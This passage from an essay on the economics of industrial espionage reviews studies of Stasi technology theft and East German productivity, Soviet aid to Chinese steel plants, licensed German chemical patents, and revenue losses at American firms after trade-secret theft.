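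The productivity gap could also have narrowed because West Germany slowed down, so Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect on each country separately in their working paper. Nearly all of the effect came from faster growth in East Germany. One more item per million euros raised East German TFP growth by 0.027 log points (p = 0.058) and changed West German TFP growth by −0.006 (p = 0.568).

The results for output per worker are slightly less clear. In one version of the analysis in the 2020 appendix, Glitz and Meyersson find that West German output per worker grew more slowly in sectors where the Stasi collected more, with an estimate of −0.014 and a p-value of 0.022. The instrumental estimates for West Germany are also negative but too imprecise to be useful. West German firms may therefore have lost something, although less than East German firms gained.

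### A few very valuable items

From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded material from one ("very valuable") to five ("no value"). They graded 40.1% of the items in the sample, and 2.8% of those received the top grade. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson replaced the single count of stolen items with a separate count for each grade. In another version, they gave each ungraded item the average grade of the informant who supplied it, rounded to a whole number, which raised the share of items with a grade to 80.3%.

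| Grade | Share of graded items | Effect, recorded grades | Effect, missing grades filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very valuable | 2.8% | −4.012 (0.892) | −3.592 (0.725) |
| Valuable | 23.8% | −0.100 (0.315) | +0.106 (0.093) |
| Average value | 66.1% | +0.123 (0.124) | +0.008 (0.030) |
| Low value | 5.8% | −1.324 (0.698) | −0.306 (0.087) |
| No value | 1.5% | −0.639 (1.571) | −0.304 (0.265) |
| Marked "no assessment" | – | +1.300 (0.306) | +0.924 (0.243) |

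Standard errors are in brackets, and a negative number means that the items helped East Germany catch up.

A very valuable item has more than 70 times the effect of the average item in the main equation. No sector received anywhere near one such item per million euros of output, so it helps to multiply the effect by the number that arrived. About 1.1% of all items were graded very valuable, the top grade. The average sector received 1.52 items per million euros over three years, of which about 0.017 would have been very valuable. At 4.0 log points each, these would have narrowed the gap by about 0.07 log points. The main equation gives about the same figure for the whole inflow (0.049 × 1.52 = 0.075), so on this rough calculation about one item in a hundred accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

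The results for the other grades do not fit this pattern well. Items of low value appear to have helped more than "valuable" ones, and those marked "no assessment" are associated with a widening gap. It is hard to see how even a useless document could make an industry less productive. More likely, the regression has too many categories for 16 sectors. The counts for different grades tend to rise and fall together, so an overestimate for one can offset an underestimate for another. For these results, Glitz and Meyersson also report only conventional standard errors, which are too small with so few sectors. It is plausible that a few items produced most of the benefit, but the exact multiple is not reliable.

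The grade may also have partly measured how ready the recipient was to use the material. An evaluator might have called a circuit design very valuable because a factory was waiting for it and had the engineers to use it, but given the same design a three if nobody had ordered it.

### Sectors close to the West

Glitz and Meyersson also divided their observations into four equal groups by the size of the initial TFP gap. The effect of one more item per million euros was −0.388 log points where East Germany was closest to the West, −0.128 in the next group, −0.065 in the third and −0.032, which is not statistically different from zero, in the group farthest behind. They think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to apply what they received, an ability known as absorptive capacity. Earlier studies of ordinary research spending had instead found higher returns in industries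 farther from the frontier.

In the 2020 appendix, the average TFP gap with the West is smallest in utilities (where East German TFP was higher), coking and petroleum, mining, and food and tobacco. The Stasi collected little on these industries, about 0.2 items per million euros of output. The gap is largest in furniture and jewellery, metalworking, woodworking and electronics, on which the Stasi collected an average of 2.9 items per million euros of output.

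The sectors closest to the West gained about 12 times as much from each item as the most backward sectors, but perhaps no more in total, because they had far fewer items. At 0.388 log points per item, the 0.2 items in the closest sectors give a gain of about 0.08 log points every three years. At 0.032 log points per item, the 2.9 items in the most backward sectors give about 0.09. The comparison is approximate because a sector can move between groups from one year to the next.

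The low volume also makes the −0.388 estimate less certain. In food and tobacco, the inflow typically varied by only 0.02 items per million euros, so the estimate extrapolates from tiny changes to a full item. Absorptive capacity is a reasonable explanation for the pattern, but some other feature of power stations, mines and refineries could also have produced it.

Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that stolen technology was most useful where the embargo made legal imports hardest to get. When they grouped observations by how far East German imports lagged behind West German ones, the estimates were −0.060, −0.073, −0.057 and −0.023, from the smallest difference to the largest, which are statistically indistinguishable. They suggest that stolen know-how and imported equipment worked better together, so a factory with no access to Western machines could do less with the documents even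 though it needed them more.

### Why the electronics gap still widened

Electronics received far more stolen material than any other sector, but East Germany still fell further behind West Germany in it. In the working paper, West German TFP in electronics was 376% higher than East German TFP in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the gap would have reached about 562% if East German firms had responded by increasing their own research, or 603% if they had not.

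East German electronics firms were about 19% as productive as West German ones in 1989, and would have been about 15% as productive without the thefts. Espionage raised their productivity by 28%. The Barcelona version reports a larger effect, which ITIF gives as 41%. Either would be a large gain in most industries, but Western chip and computer makers were improving so fast that the gap still widened.

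There is some direct evidence that the material reached production. The American Economic Association reproduces a chart from the published article that compares East Germany's output of microcomputers and personal computers with the number of Stasi items with the keywords "Intel", "Zilog" (another American chip maker) and "Mikrorechner" (microcomputer). The two rose and fell together, as did the output of polyester fibre and the number of items about it. This would be expected if factories used the stolen designs, but also if planners decided to make more computers and told the Stasi to collect whatever might help.

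The 562% is also less certain than the economy-wide average, because the simulation applies the same effect per item to every sector, while the comparison by size of gap shows a small and uncertain effect where East Germany was far behind. The coefficient of 0.027 in the June simulation happens to be close to the −0.032 for the most backward group, so the two results are at least compatible. The published coefficient of −0.052 would imply a considerably larger benefit to electronics, but that estimate would be less credible.

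### How long a gain lasted

Glitz and Meyersson do not estimate how long the benefit of a theft lasted, but their coefficients imply that a sector kept only about 41% of any gain after three years. Their main equation includes the initial TFP gap, with a coefficient of −0.589. If theft has made a sector's gap 0.10 log points narrower than usual and the Stasi delivers nothing extra, the gap will therefore widen by about 0.059 over the next three years.

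Suppose the Stasi spies at one standard deviation above its normal level for three years, and this narrows the gap by 0.069 log points. Three years later, 41.1% of that gain remains, or 0.028 log points, and after another three years 0.012 remains. If the Stasi keeps spying at the higher level, each new gain adds to what is left of the earlier ones. The total levels off at 0.117 log points (0.069 / 0.589), where the 58.9% lost every three years equals the new gain.

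| Years since the gain appeared | Single burst | Constant extra flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.114 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.117 |

The published coefficients (−0.052 and −0.564) give almost the same pattern. A gain of 0.073 shrinks to 0.032 and then 0.014, and the gain from a constant flow levels off at 0.129. In both cases, half of a gain disappears in about two and a half years.

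The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the national totals. With the average inflow of 1.52 items, the published coefficients give a long-run gain of 0.052 × 1.52 / 0.564 = 0.140 log points, close to the 0.143 that corresponds to the 13.3%. The June 2017 coefficients give 0.082, close to the 0.083 from the simulation without extra East German research. The 13.3% is therefore best thought of as a level that East Germany could hold only while the deliveries continued. If the Stasi had stopped them in 1980, little of the benefit would have remained by 1989.

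The equation does not show why the gains faded. The stolen technology may have become obsolete as West German firms moved on to something better. Or perhaps East German engineers would have worked it out themselves a few years later, from journals or by taking products apart, so the theft only saved them time.

The estimate may also overstate how fast the gap faded, possibly because of measurement error. If statisticians overstate a sector's gap by 0.10 log points in one year and get it right three years later, the gap will seem to have closed by 0.10 when nothing has changed. Such errors make deviations look more temporary than they are. Random errors in single years are probably not the main problem, because they would make the gap appear to close especially fast from one year to the next. The working paper's yearly coefficient of −0.261 compounds to a 60% decline over three years, close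 to the 59% implied by the three-year coefficient of −0.589. Errors that persist for several years, for example in the pricing of a new product, could still matter.

A short panel (data on the same sectors over a limited number of years) causes a similar bias, because the equation estimates each sector's usual gap from the same few years that it uses to measure how quickly the gap returns to that level. If a gap drifts slowly upwards for 20 years, the estimated usual level will lie in the middle of the drift, and the early and late years will look like temporary departures from it. Glitz and Meyersson expect this bias to be small because they have 20 years of data, but those years contain only five separate three-year changes for each sector. When they also gave each sector its own trend, the coefficient became −1.201, which implausibly implies that a gain disappears completely within three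 years and then turns into a loss.

The long-run benefit depends heavily on this coefficient. If the true figure were −0.3, a gain of 0.069 log points would still be worth 0.034 after six years, and a constant flow would eventually be worth 0.23, twice the table's figure.

### Fewer East German patents

Espionage also seems to have crowded out some of East Germany's own research. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson find that one more stolen item per million euros of output reduced East German patent applications over the next three years by 0.115 per million euros (p = 0.074). West German patenting did not change. East German firms filed an average of 0.31 applications per million euros, and the average inflow of stolen items would have lowered that by about 0.17. On these figures, the firms would have filed roughly 50% more applications without the spying.

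The result is more robust than the productivity estimate in some respects. The effect is slightly larger in Glitz and Meyersson's 2020 appendix, at −0.144 (p = 0.047), and larger still with either instrument, at −0.236 using the informants of 1970 (p = 0.002) and −0.620 using the departures (p = 0.182).

Patents can fall without an equal fall in research, however, because a firm that copies a West German process has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to adapt it. The Stasi estimated that it had saved East Germany about 75 million East German marks in research spending, which is small beside the other benefits it claimed.

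In the June simulation, the lost research lowered East Germany's TFP by about 0.022 log points, roughly a quarter of the gross gain of 0.083. This figure depends on how much a patent adds to productivity, which is estimated imprecisely at 0.058, with a standard error of 0.044. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the loss would be about 0.055 log points and the net gain less than 0.03. The simulation also counts only patents, so it leaves out other losses, such as a laboratory's failure to train the next decade's engineers.

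### The benefits and the spy service's budget

To estimate what espionage was worth in 1988, Glitz and Meyersson divided the total output of the 16 sectors, 74.7 billion euros in 1995 prices, by 1.065, the ratio of actual TFP to TFP without espionage in that year. This gives an output of 70.1 billion euros without espionage. The benefit is the difference, 4.6 billion euros, or about 7.3 billion West German marks at the time.

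The cost estimate is based on a statement by Werner Großmann, the last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service. He told a parliamentary committee in the 1990s that the service's yearly operational budget had been about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. At the unofficial exchange rate of 4.4 to 1, that is about 17.5 million West German marks in total, so the benefit was more than 400 times the budget. ITIF puts the benefit at 5.8 billion euros and the cost at 11 million, a ratio of more than 500 to 1.

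These ratios are much too precise for what is known about the cost. The budget covers the whole foreign intelligence service, including its political spies, so in that respect it overstates the cost of industrial espionage. But it was an operational budget, so it probably excludes the salaries of the roughly 260 full-time staff in the science and technology branch. It also covers a single year, although some informants had taken decades to place. And it leaves out the research that East German firms gave up and the time engineers in research institutes spent trying to make stolen designs work. It omits factory investment too, but this matters less because TFP already accounts for capital.

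Even if the true cost was ten times the budget, the benefit would still be about 40 times the cost. The estimate of the benefit is more doubtful. Horst Vogel, the long-time head of the Stasi's science and technology branch, later published the agency's own yearly estimates, which rose from around 300 million East German marks in the 1970s to more than 1.5 billion at the end of the 1980s. At the unofficial exchange rate, 1.5 billion was about 340 million West German marks, less than a twentieth of the economists' figure. An agency that wants to justify its budget does not usually understate its achievements, but the Stasi may have counted only the direct savings it could trace to particular documents, while the TFP estimate includes anything that followed from those documents. The regression estimate may also include some effects of East Germany's industrial policy.

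A larger budget would not have brought another 400 marks for every extra mark spent. If one item in a hundred produced nearly all of the benefit, the return on more spying depended on finding more such items, and the Stasi could not tell its informants to deliver only those.

### Success or failure

Macrakis, in *Seduced by Secrets*, argues that the Stasi became so absorbed in espionage for its own sake that it lost sight of its original goals. She considers its scientific and technical spying ultimately a failure, because secrecy prevented the open discussion that good research depends on. East Germany also put more and more of its resources into stealing technology, and its own ability to innovate suffered. Glitz and Meyersson confirm part of her argument with their patent results, but conclude that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success."

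The 1-megabit chip best supports Macrakis's argument. She reconstructed the case from the Stasi's files for her 2004 article *Does Effective Espionage Lead to Success in Science and Technology?* The Stasi recorded that several of its deliveries had helped to "partly realize" Carl Zeiss Jena's order, but the resulting chip was late and far too expensive. Documents and samples could not replace the suppliers, equipment and manufacturing experience needed to make the chip cheaply.

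An econometric study could still count a project like this as a partial success. If East Germany would have had no such chip without the Stasi, or would have had it several years later, espionage raised productivity above what it would otherwise have been. Glitz and Meyersson ask only whether a sector did better with more stolen information than it would have with less. Macrakis compares the outcome with what the East German leadership wanted, which from the 1970s was to become a world leader in computer technology. Against that goal, the electronics figures look terrible whether or not espionage improved them.

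The national figures can also support either view. West German TFP was 210% higher than East German TFP in 1972, 235% higher in 1979 and 189% higher in 1989. So East Germany caught up somewhat in the 1980s, while the Stasi was collecting more and more material, but West German industry was still nearly three times as productive in 1989. The timing of the catch-up does not count as evidence in the main equation, which removes changes common to all sectors.

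The grades help to reconcile the two accounts. Erich Mielke, who headed the Stasi from 1957 to 1989, described its goal as acquiring Western technical information "in steadily increasing volume". By 1988 the Stasi was taking in more than 15,000 items a year. Most of them probably made no difference to any factory, but someone still had to register, describe and distribute each one. A historian reading these files will see a great deal of wasted effort. The average return could still be high, because a few items were worth so much.

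Macrakis herself does not seem to think the study refutes her work. Georgia Tech, where she taught, quotes her telling *Science* magazine that the economists "basically quantified what I did [already] in a qualitative way." According to the *Science* article's headline, espionage had paid off until it backfired.

The economists and Macrakis disagree about what East Germany would have done without the Stasi. In the economists' simulation, firms respond to the loss of stolen technology by applying for more patents, and everything else stays the same. If Macrakis is right, a government that could not steal might have allowed its scientists more contact with the outside world and built better laboratories. The results would have taken more than three years to appear. No regression on data from 1970 to 1989 can test this, because East Germany did not take that course in any sector. It is also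 unclear how much more openness the ruling party would have tolerated.

There is only weak evidence that espionage made East German products more attractive to foreign customers. If it had made them much better, exports should have risen in the sectors that received the most material. Across 86 products, Glitz and Meyersson found that exports tended to grow faster with more espionage, but the estimate (+0.064) is not statistically significant (p = 0.176). The two instrumental-variable estimates are +0.212 and −0.002, and neither is close to significant.

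After reunification, East German firms suddenly lost their main source of foreign technology and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson presume that the country's investment in espionage lost much of its value at that point. They leave open whether dependence on stolen technology was one reason East German industry did so badly in the 1990s.

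## Other foreign technology transfers, with and without know-how

The Stasi's records show how much material reached East Germany, but rarely how much help the receiving factory had in using it. Transfers that a government makes openly, or forces on the owner, are easier to study because contracts, licences and plant reports record what arrived and when, and the recipient has no reason to hide the transfer. Sometimes one factory received machines along with people to explain them, while a similar factory received only the machines. Economists can compare the two to estimate the effect of the explanation.

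### Soviet steel plants in China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", a group of large industrial sites (139 in the end) modelled on Soviet factories. Each plant was supposed to get Soviet machinery, blueprints and experts, who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians. Almost everything arrived late, and in July 1960, as relations between the two governments broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment.

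Giorcelli and Li's *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2026) uses this interruption to study 304 steel plants. When it occurred, 98 had received both equipment and training, 91 only equipment, and 115 neither. All of them had started production with old Chinese equipment while they waited, so their performance before any Soviet aid is also on record.

Chance seems to have played a large part in which plants received Soviet equipment and training. Planners meant the plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan to be copies of the same Soviet blast-furnace plant. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan were shipped in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet training team was late because its translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese, so it only had time to train workers at Baotou. Gardner Clark, a steel specialist who visited in the early 1960s, found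 systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found modern equipment, but also workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", many flawed products and an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

The same pattern appears across the 304 plants. The table gives the differences in steel output that Giorcelli and Li estimate.

| Years after the transfer | Equipment only, compared with no Soviet aid | Equipment and training, compared with equipment only |
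|---|---|---|
| 2 | No clear difference | 7.9% higher |
| 7 | 12.0% higher | – |
| 20 | Advantage disappearing | 19.1% higher |
| 40 | No clear difference | 48.7% higher |

TFP, measured here in tons of steel, followed a similar pattern. Plants that received only equipment were 7.0% more productive than unaided plants after six years, but that advantage also faded. The additional effect of training grew from 7.6% after two years to 46.4% after 40.

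Some of the training had immediate benefits. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to determine the chemical composition of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. They also taught preventive maintenance. Trained plants had less unexpected downtime, less scrap and fewer products rejected by customers than plants with the same equipment but no training.

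The growing difference in later decades has more to do with which plants adopted new technology after the Soviet equipment became obsolete in the late 1960s. Trained plants were more likely to adopt the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and continuous casting, which replaced the pouring of steel into separate moulds. China was largely cut off from foreign technology at the time, so the plants had to do much of this themselves. The Soviet training had included how to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants later opened technical schools too. Plants that had received only equipment were no more likely to adopt either technology than plants that had received nothing. After 1978, Chinese plants could buy Western machines, and having once owned good Soviet ones was no longer an advantage.

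The comparison assumes that the delays were unrelated to how promising a plant was. Giorcelli and Li find that the three groups had similar output, workforces, planned delivery dates and access to coal beforehand, and that their performance had been moving in parallel. The government also did not later give the aided plants noticeably more loans or materials. The study uses internal industry reports of physical tonnage, which customers could check against deliveries, and this reduces the concern about Chinese statistics from this period. A difference that lasted for 40 years would also be hard to fabricate.

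However, know-how in the study is a broad package of engineering, factory organisation, quality control and lessons in mathematics and physics. No plant received the training without the equipment, so the study cannot show what the experts would have achieved with old Chinese furnaces. The 48.7% also reflects how the trained plants used their head start during the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s.

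In an earlier version of *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li compared projects that received Soviet technology and know-how with projects that China completed alone, and reported that Soviet technology had "large and persistent effects". In the 2026 version, they separated equipment from training and found that the effects persisted only where projects received both.

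The result does not seem to be limited to steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that received only equipment did no better in 1985 than firms with no Soviet aid, while trained firms were 38.4% more productive than firms with only equipment. From 1998 to 2013 the difference was 48.3%. But benefits to individual firms do not necessarily produce a lasting benefit for their region. Giorcelli and Li cite work by Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties hosting the projects were ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost all of that advantage by 2010 because they had specialised too narrowly.

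The gains from the Stasi's thefts seem to have faded faster than those from Soviet machines, perhaps because equipment such as a blast furnace keeps working for a long time even if nobody in the plant could design its replacement. The East German estimates imply that half of a gain disappeared in about two and a half years. In Chinese plants that received only Soviet equipment, the advantage peaked after seven years and disappeared over the following decade or so.

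### German patents in American hands

During the First World War the United States confiscated German property, including thousands of chemical patents. German firms had dominated synthetic organic chemistry, which includes dyes and many drugs, and American firms were far behind. From 1919 the new Chemical Foundation licensed these patents to American firms at low rates, mostly before the end of 1922. The German owners had no say, which makes the episode closer to theft than the Soviet programme was.

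Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, examine whether American inventors then became more productive in the same fields. They divide 19 classes of chemical patents into 7,248 narrow subclasses, 336 of which included at least one of the 727 licensed patents. They compare the number of new patents by American inventors in these subclasses and in the others, before and after the war. General changes in American chemistry, such as better universities or tariffs on imported chemicals, should have affected both groups of subclasses.

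In the main estimate, licensed subclasses gained 0.151 more American patents a year than the others, an increase of about 24% relative to the postwar average of 0.619 per subclass. Moser and Voena summarise their results as an increase of about 20%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, show no such increase, which counts against the explanation that these fields were simply promising for all inventors.

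The size of the effect depends on how one counts patents that the Patent Office lists in several subclasses, as it often does. When Moser and Voena count only each patent's main subclass, the increase is 8% and no longer statistically significant, although the number of licences in a subclass still has a clear effect. But the simple comparison may understate the licences' effect, because American firms tended to take licences in fields where they were weakest. An instrumental-variable estimate, based on how many confiscated patents were available in each field, is larger.

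The increase took a long time to appear. Licensed and unlicensed subclasses first differ clearly among patents granted in 1927, and the full effect appears only from 1931. The Patent Office took two or three years to grant a patent, so American inventors probably made most of these inventions from about 1928 onwards, six to nine years after most of the licences were issued. The effect remained strong through the 1930s.

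Moser and Voena give examples of the firms' difficulties in the meantime. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired the German firm Bayer's patents and all its production machinery in the United States, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and the patents were deliberately obscure. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green, and the company needed years of experiments even though it had bought information from a British company that owned a confiscated German plant. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the German patents and failed.

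German firms had deliberately left important details out of their patents. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures but said little about the catalyst. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

The patents were public, so American chemists could have read them before the war. The licences gave their employers permission to use the inventions, and most of the learning came from trying to make the products. The data on Du Pont fit this explanation. A licence raised Du Pont's patenting in that field about four times as much when Du Pont held it as when another firm did, although Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it already planned to do research. Stealing a secret process, unlike licensing a patent, provides information that was not public, but the recipient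 may also need years of failed attempts to make the product.

These results differ from those for East Germany, where more stolen material was associated with fewer domestic patents. One possible reason is that many competing American firms could license the same technology, so each had to improve on it to get ahead. Another is that, unlike East German firms, they did not have to hide where their knowledge came from. These explanations are only guesses, because the periods, industries and economic systems are so different.

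The original owners seem to have continued their research. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?*, a follow-up study of patents in Germany, finds that firms whose patents the Americans had licensed began to patent more in the affected fields. One of its estimates is a 25% overall increase in patents that owners thought worth renewing. More competition may have pushed the firms to invent. However, the confiscation was a one-off wartime measure, and firms that expect to lose every new invention might react differently.

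### The Soviet bomb and the IBM System/360

For two of the best-known Soviet cases, the only estimates of how much time copying saved are historians' judgements. These are informed guesses about what would have happened without copying, and they have no comparison group or margin of error.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this information, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. The estimate is plausible because Soviet physicists were also working on their own lighter, more powerful design, which they tested successfully in 1951. With or without espionage, the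 country had to build the uranium mines, reactors and processing plants.

The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, needed only a small number of working bombs and was willing to spend almost any amount on them. A computer industry has to make thousands of reliable machines at a reasonable cost and then replace them with better ones.

IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to use them as the basis for a common family of computers for the communist countries. The first models went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor, System/370. East Germany made one of the larger models in the common family.

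The main saving was in software, because a compatible machine could run IBM's programs. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's main operating system for the 360, estimated that the work took about 5,000 person-years. At that rate, a thousand Soviet programmers would have needed five years to write an equivalent. This is only a rough indication of the time saved, since a Soviet system could have been simpler. There is no generally accepted estimate.

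Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the successful Soviet BESM-6 computer, opposed the decision to copy IBM. Boris Malinovsky, an engineer who later wrote a history of Soviet computing, considered it a serious mistake that tied the country to following IBM. In *Industrial Espionage*, Farley similarly thinks that Soviet technology theft in general often led to "technical dead-ends rather than sustained progress". These judgements are hard to test because nobody knows how well the Soviet Union's own designs would have done with the same money. They might also have fallen behind Western computers.

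### Can a country steal a fighter jet?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905. It bought foreign examples, studied them and improved on them, and by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Imperial Germany also matched Britain's new battleships quickly. Gilli and Gilli contrast these cases with China's long effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

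They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each new component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of components. In a jet engine, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

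A country needs a very advanced industry before it can use a stolen design. It also needs tacit knowledge, which is spread across thousands of designers, engineers and workers, so recruiting one of them is not enough. In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli adds that stolen designs may be out of date or incomplete, and may not show how to make the materials or fit the parts together. He still thinks having them is much better than not having them.

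Political scientists usually reply that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find a way to get it. Some also think this is getting easier. Michael Horowitz, who debated the article with the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), had earlier warned that closer links between military and commercial technology could make weapons increasingly "lootable". Mauro Gilli answers that determination cannot replace experience. In 2019 he noted that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

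This example is now dated. By 2021 China was equipping its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, and in 2023 a J-20 reportedly flew with two engines of a newer, more powerful type. The Gillis said that catching up would take a long time, not that it was impossible, and four decades is consistent with that. But readers who took the article to mean that China's engine problems would protect the American lead indefinitely were too optimistic.

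A more basic problem is that the Gillis ask whether China has matched the United States, and the answer does not show how much China gained from spying. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) also treats catching up as the more interesting question, and quotes the Gillis on Chinese hacking in 2007, 2009 and 2011. A country can gain a great deal from theft and still be far behind, as East Germany was in electronics. Measuring China's gain would require knowing how good the J-20 would have been without the thefts, and two historical cases cannot settle that.

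The argument is also about a demanding kind of product. A fighter 20% worse than its opponent may lose, while steel 20% worse can still go into a bridge. Much of the difficulty also comes from making and assembling physical parts, so the argument applies less to a trained AI model, which largely works as soon as someone copies its files.

### Theft without a teacher

Soviet trainers spent years in the Chinese plants, where they could see problems and answer questions. An East German engineer with a stolen process description could at best ask the Stasi for another document and wait for it. A legal transfer with training should therefore raise productivity more than theft of the same technology by the same recipient, so its effect is in that respect an upper bound on the effect of theft.

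The Chinese plants that received equipment but no training are a closer comparison to espionage, although a thief often has only the documents. These plants received blueprints and complete sets of machinery that the Soviet Union had built for them, and their advantage was still gone after about 20 years.

But 12% is not necessarily a ceiling for every industry, because China had very few trained engineers. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the technical staff in its factories had any education beyond technical middle school. American chemical firms had much better-educated staff and learned to use the German inventions without the Germans, although it took them most of a decade. A country close to the frontier may need much less teaching, which would fit the higher East German returns in sectors closer to the West.

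Theft can also bring in technology that no owner would hand over. Even a willing seller can withhold the best parts. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru complained that British and American firms did this by not letting Indians manage the most important parts of their plants. The Stasi's most valuable items were probably things that West German firms would not have sold at any reasonable price. Without theft, such technology would not be transferred at all, so the gains from legal transfers do not set an upper limit on the gains from theft.

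A state can also try to steal know-how by recruiting people who have done the work, as American spies did in Britain around 1800. One experienced operator may be enough to get a spinning machine running. If the Gillis are right about modern fighters, a state would have to hire a large part of the workforce, which is hard to do secretly.

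## Revenue and research spending at American firms after espionage

The Stasi's thefts seem to have cost West German firms little, partly because those firms shared few customers with their East German counterparts. American firms often compete directly with the Chinese companies that obtain their secrets, so they have more to lose. In a March 2026 draft, Kao and Tadepalli estimate that a successful theft reduces the victim's revenue by about 40% within five years.

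### The 164 incidents

To build their list, Kao and Tadepalli searched CourtListener, a non-profit database of court records, for cases under the Economic Espionage Act, and checked roughly 3,000 pages on Justice Department websites by hand. They added cases collected by think tanks, journalists and legal scholars, and hacks announced by security companies. They left out breaches in which hackers took only customer information such as passwords.

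The list has 164 attempted thefts. In 126 of them the information reached the intended recipient, and the other 38 failed. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 129 of the 164 to China.

Court filings often withhold the victim's name, so Kao and Tadepalli inferred it where they could from other clues, such as the suspect's employer on LinkedIn. They identified 142 victims, of which 108 had been listed on a stock exchange at some point or belonged to a listed company. The estimates of lost revenue come from these 108 because they have public accounts.

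Semiconductor firms appear most often (10 times), followed by makers of plastics (6) and paint (5). The list also includes two thefts from soft-drink companies. By one classification, 88% of the targeted industries make dual-use goods, compared with 47% of all industries. In more than half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its narrowly defined industry.

The sample mixes hacking with theft by employees, and state-directed theft with theft for private profit. Kao and Tadepalli record which incidents were hacks but estimate one average effect for all incidents. A spy agency that copies files from abroad may do quite different damage from a manager who leaves with the files and knows the customers.

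The Chinese share of cases also depends on whom American prosecutors pursued. According to the legal scholar Andrew Kim, defendants of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged under the act from 1997 to 2008 and 52% from 2009 to 2015. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" that prioritized technology theft benefiting China. A list that relies heavily on prosecutions will include more Chinese cases when prosecutors look harder for them, though Chinese espionage may well have increased over this period too.

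### What happened to Orbit Irrigation

The Orbit case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of stolen information from other damage. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Charges Filed In Case Involving Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2012), Janice Kuang Capener ran Orbit's plant in Ningbo, China, from 2005 to 2009, and allegedly took customer, pricing and sales data from the company's databases. The Chinese competitor, Zhejiang Hongchen, already made some of Orbit's products under contract. It allegedly supplied sprinklers without upfront payment to a company Capener had set up in California, which offered them to Orbit's customers at lower prices.

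The defendants allegedly also harmed Orbit in ways that did not require its secrets. Hongchen raised the cost of the products it made for Orbit, despite an agreement not to, and the defendants complained anonymously to Walmart about conditions at Orbit's factory. If Orbit's sales fell afterwards, an event study would attribute the whole decline to espionage.

Prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese state was involved. According to a later Department of Justice case list, Capener pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and received 90 days in prison. Hongchen also pleaded guilty and had to pay a $100,000 fine and $300,000 in restitution. The case against Hongchen's owner was dismissed.

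### Comparing victims with their competitors

Kao and Tadepalli compare each victim with other listed firms in the same narrow industry, such as makers of paints and varnishes, from four years before the theft began to ten years after. In slightly simplified notation, their equation for firm i in year t is

log revenue(i, t) = Σ γ(k) × D(k, i, t) + α(i) + β(industry, t) + ε

D(k, i, t) is 1 if exactly k years have passed since the theft at firm i began, and 0 otherwise. Each γ(k) measures how much the gap between victims and their competitors had changed k years after the theft began, relative to a base year. The constants α(i) and β(industry, t) remove permanent differences between firms and anything that affects a whole industry in a given year, such as a recession. ε is again the unexplained remainder.

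A 40% revenue loss in this kind of study doesn't necessarily mean that the firm shrank, because the loss is measured relative to competitors. Suppose a victim's revenue grows by 0.10 log points (about 11%) between the base year and the fifth year after the theft, while its competitors' revenue grows by 0.60. The victim's revenue is then 0.50 log points, or about 39%, lower than it would have been if it had kept up with them.

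The data cover 23,830 firms from 1995 to 2024. If a firm was a victim more than once, Kao and Tadepalli count years from the first theft and drop the later ones. This lets them follow each firm for longer, but the estimates for later years may include damage from further thefts. Those estimates also rely on older cases, since the data follow a theft that began in 2018 for only six years.

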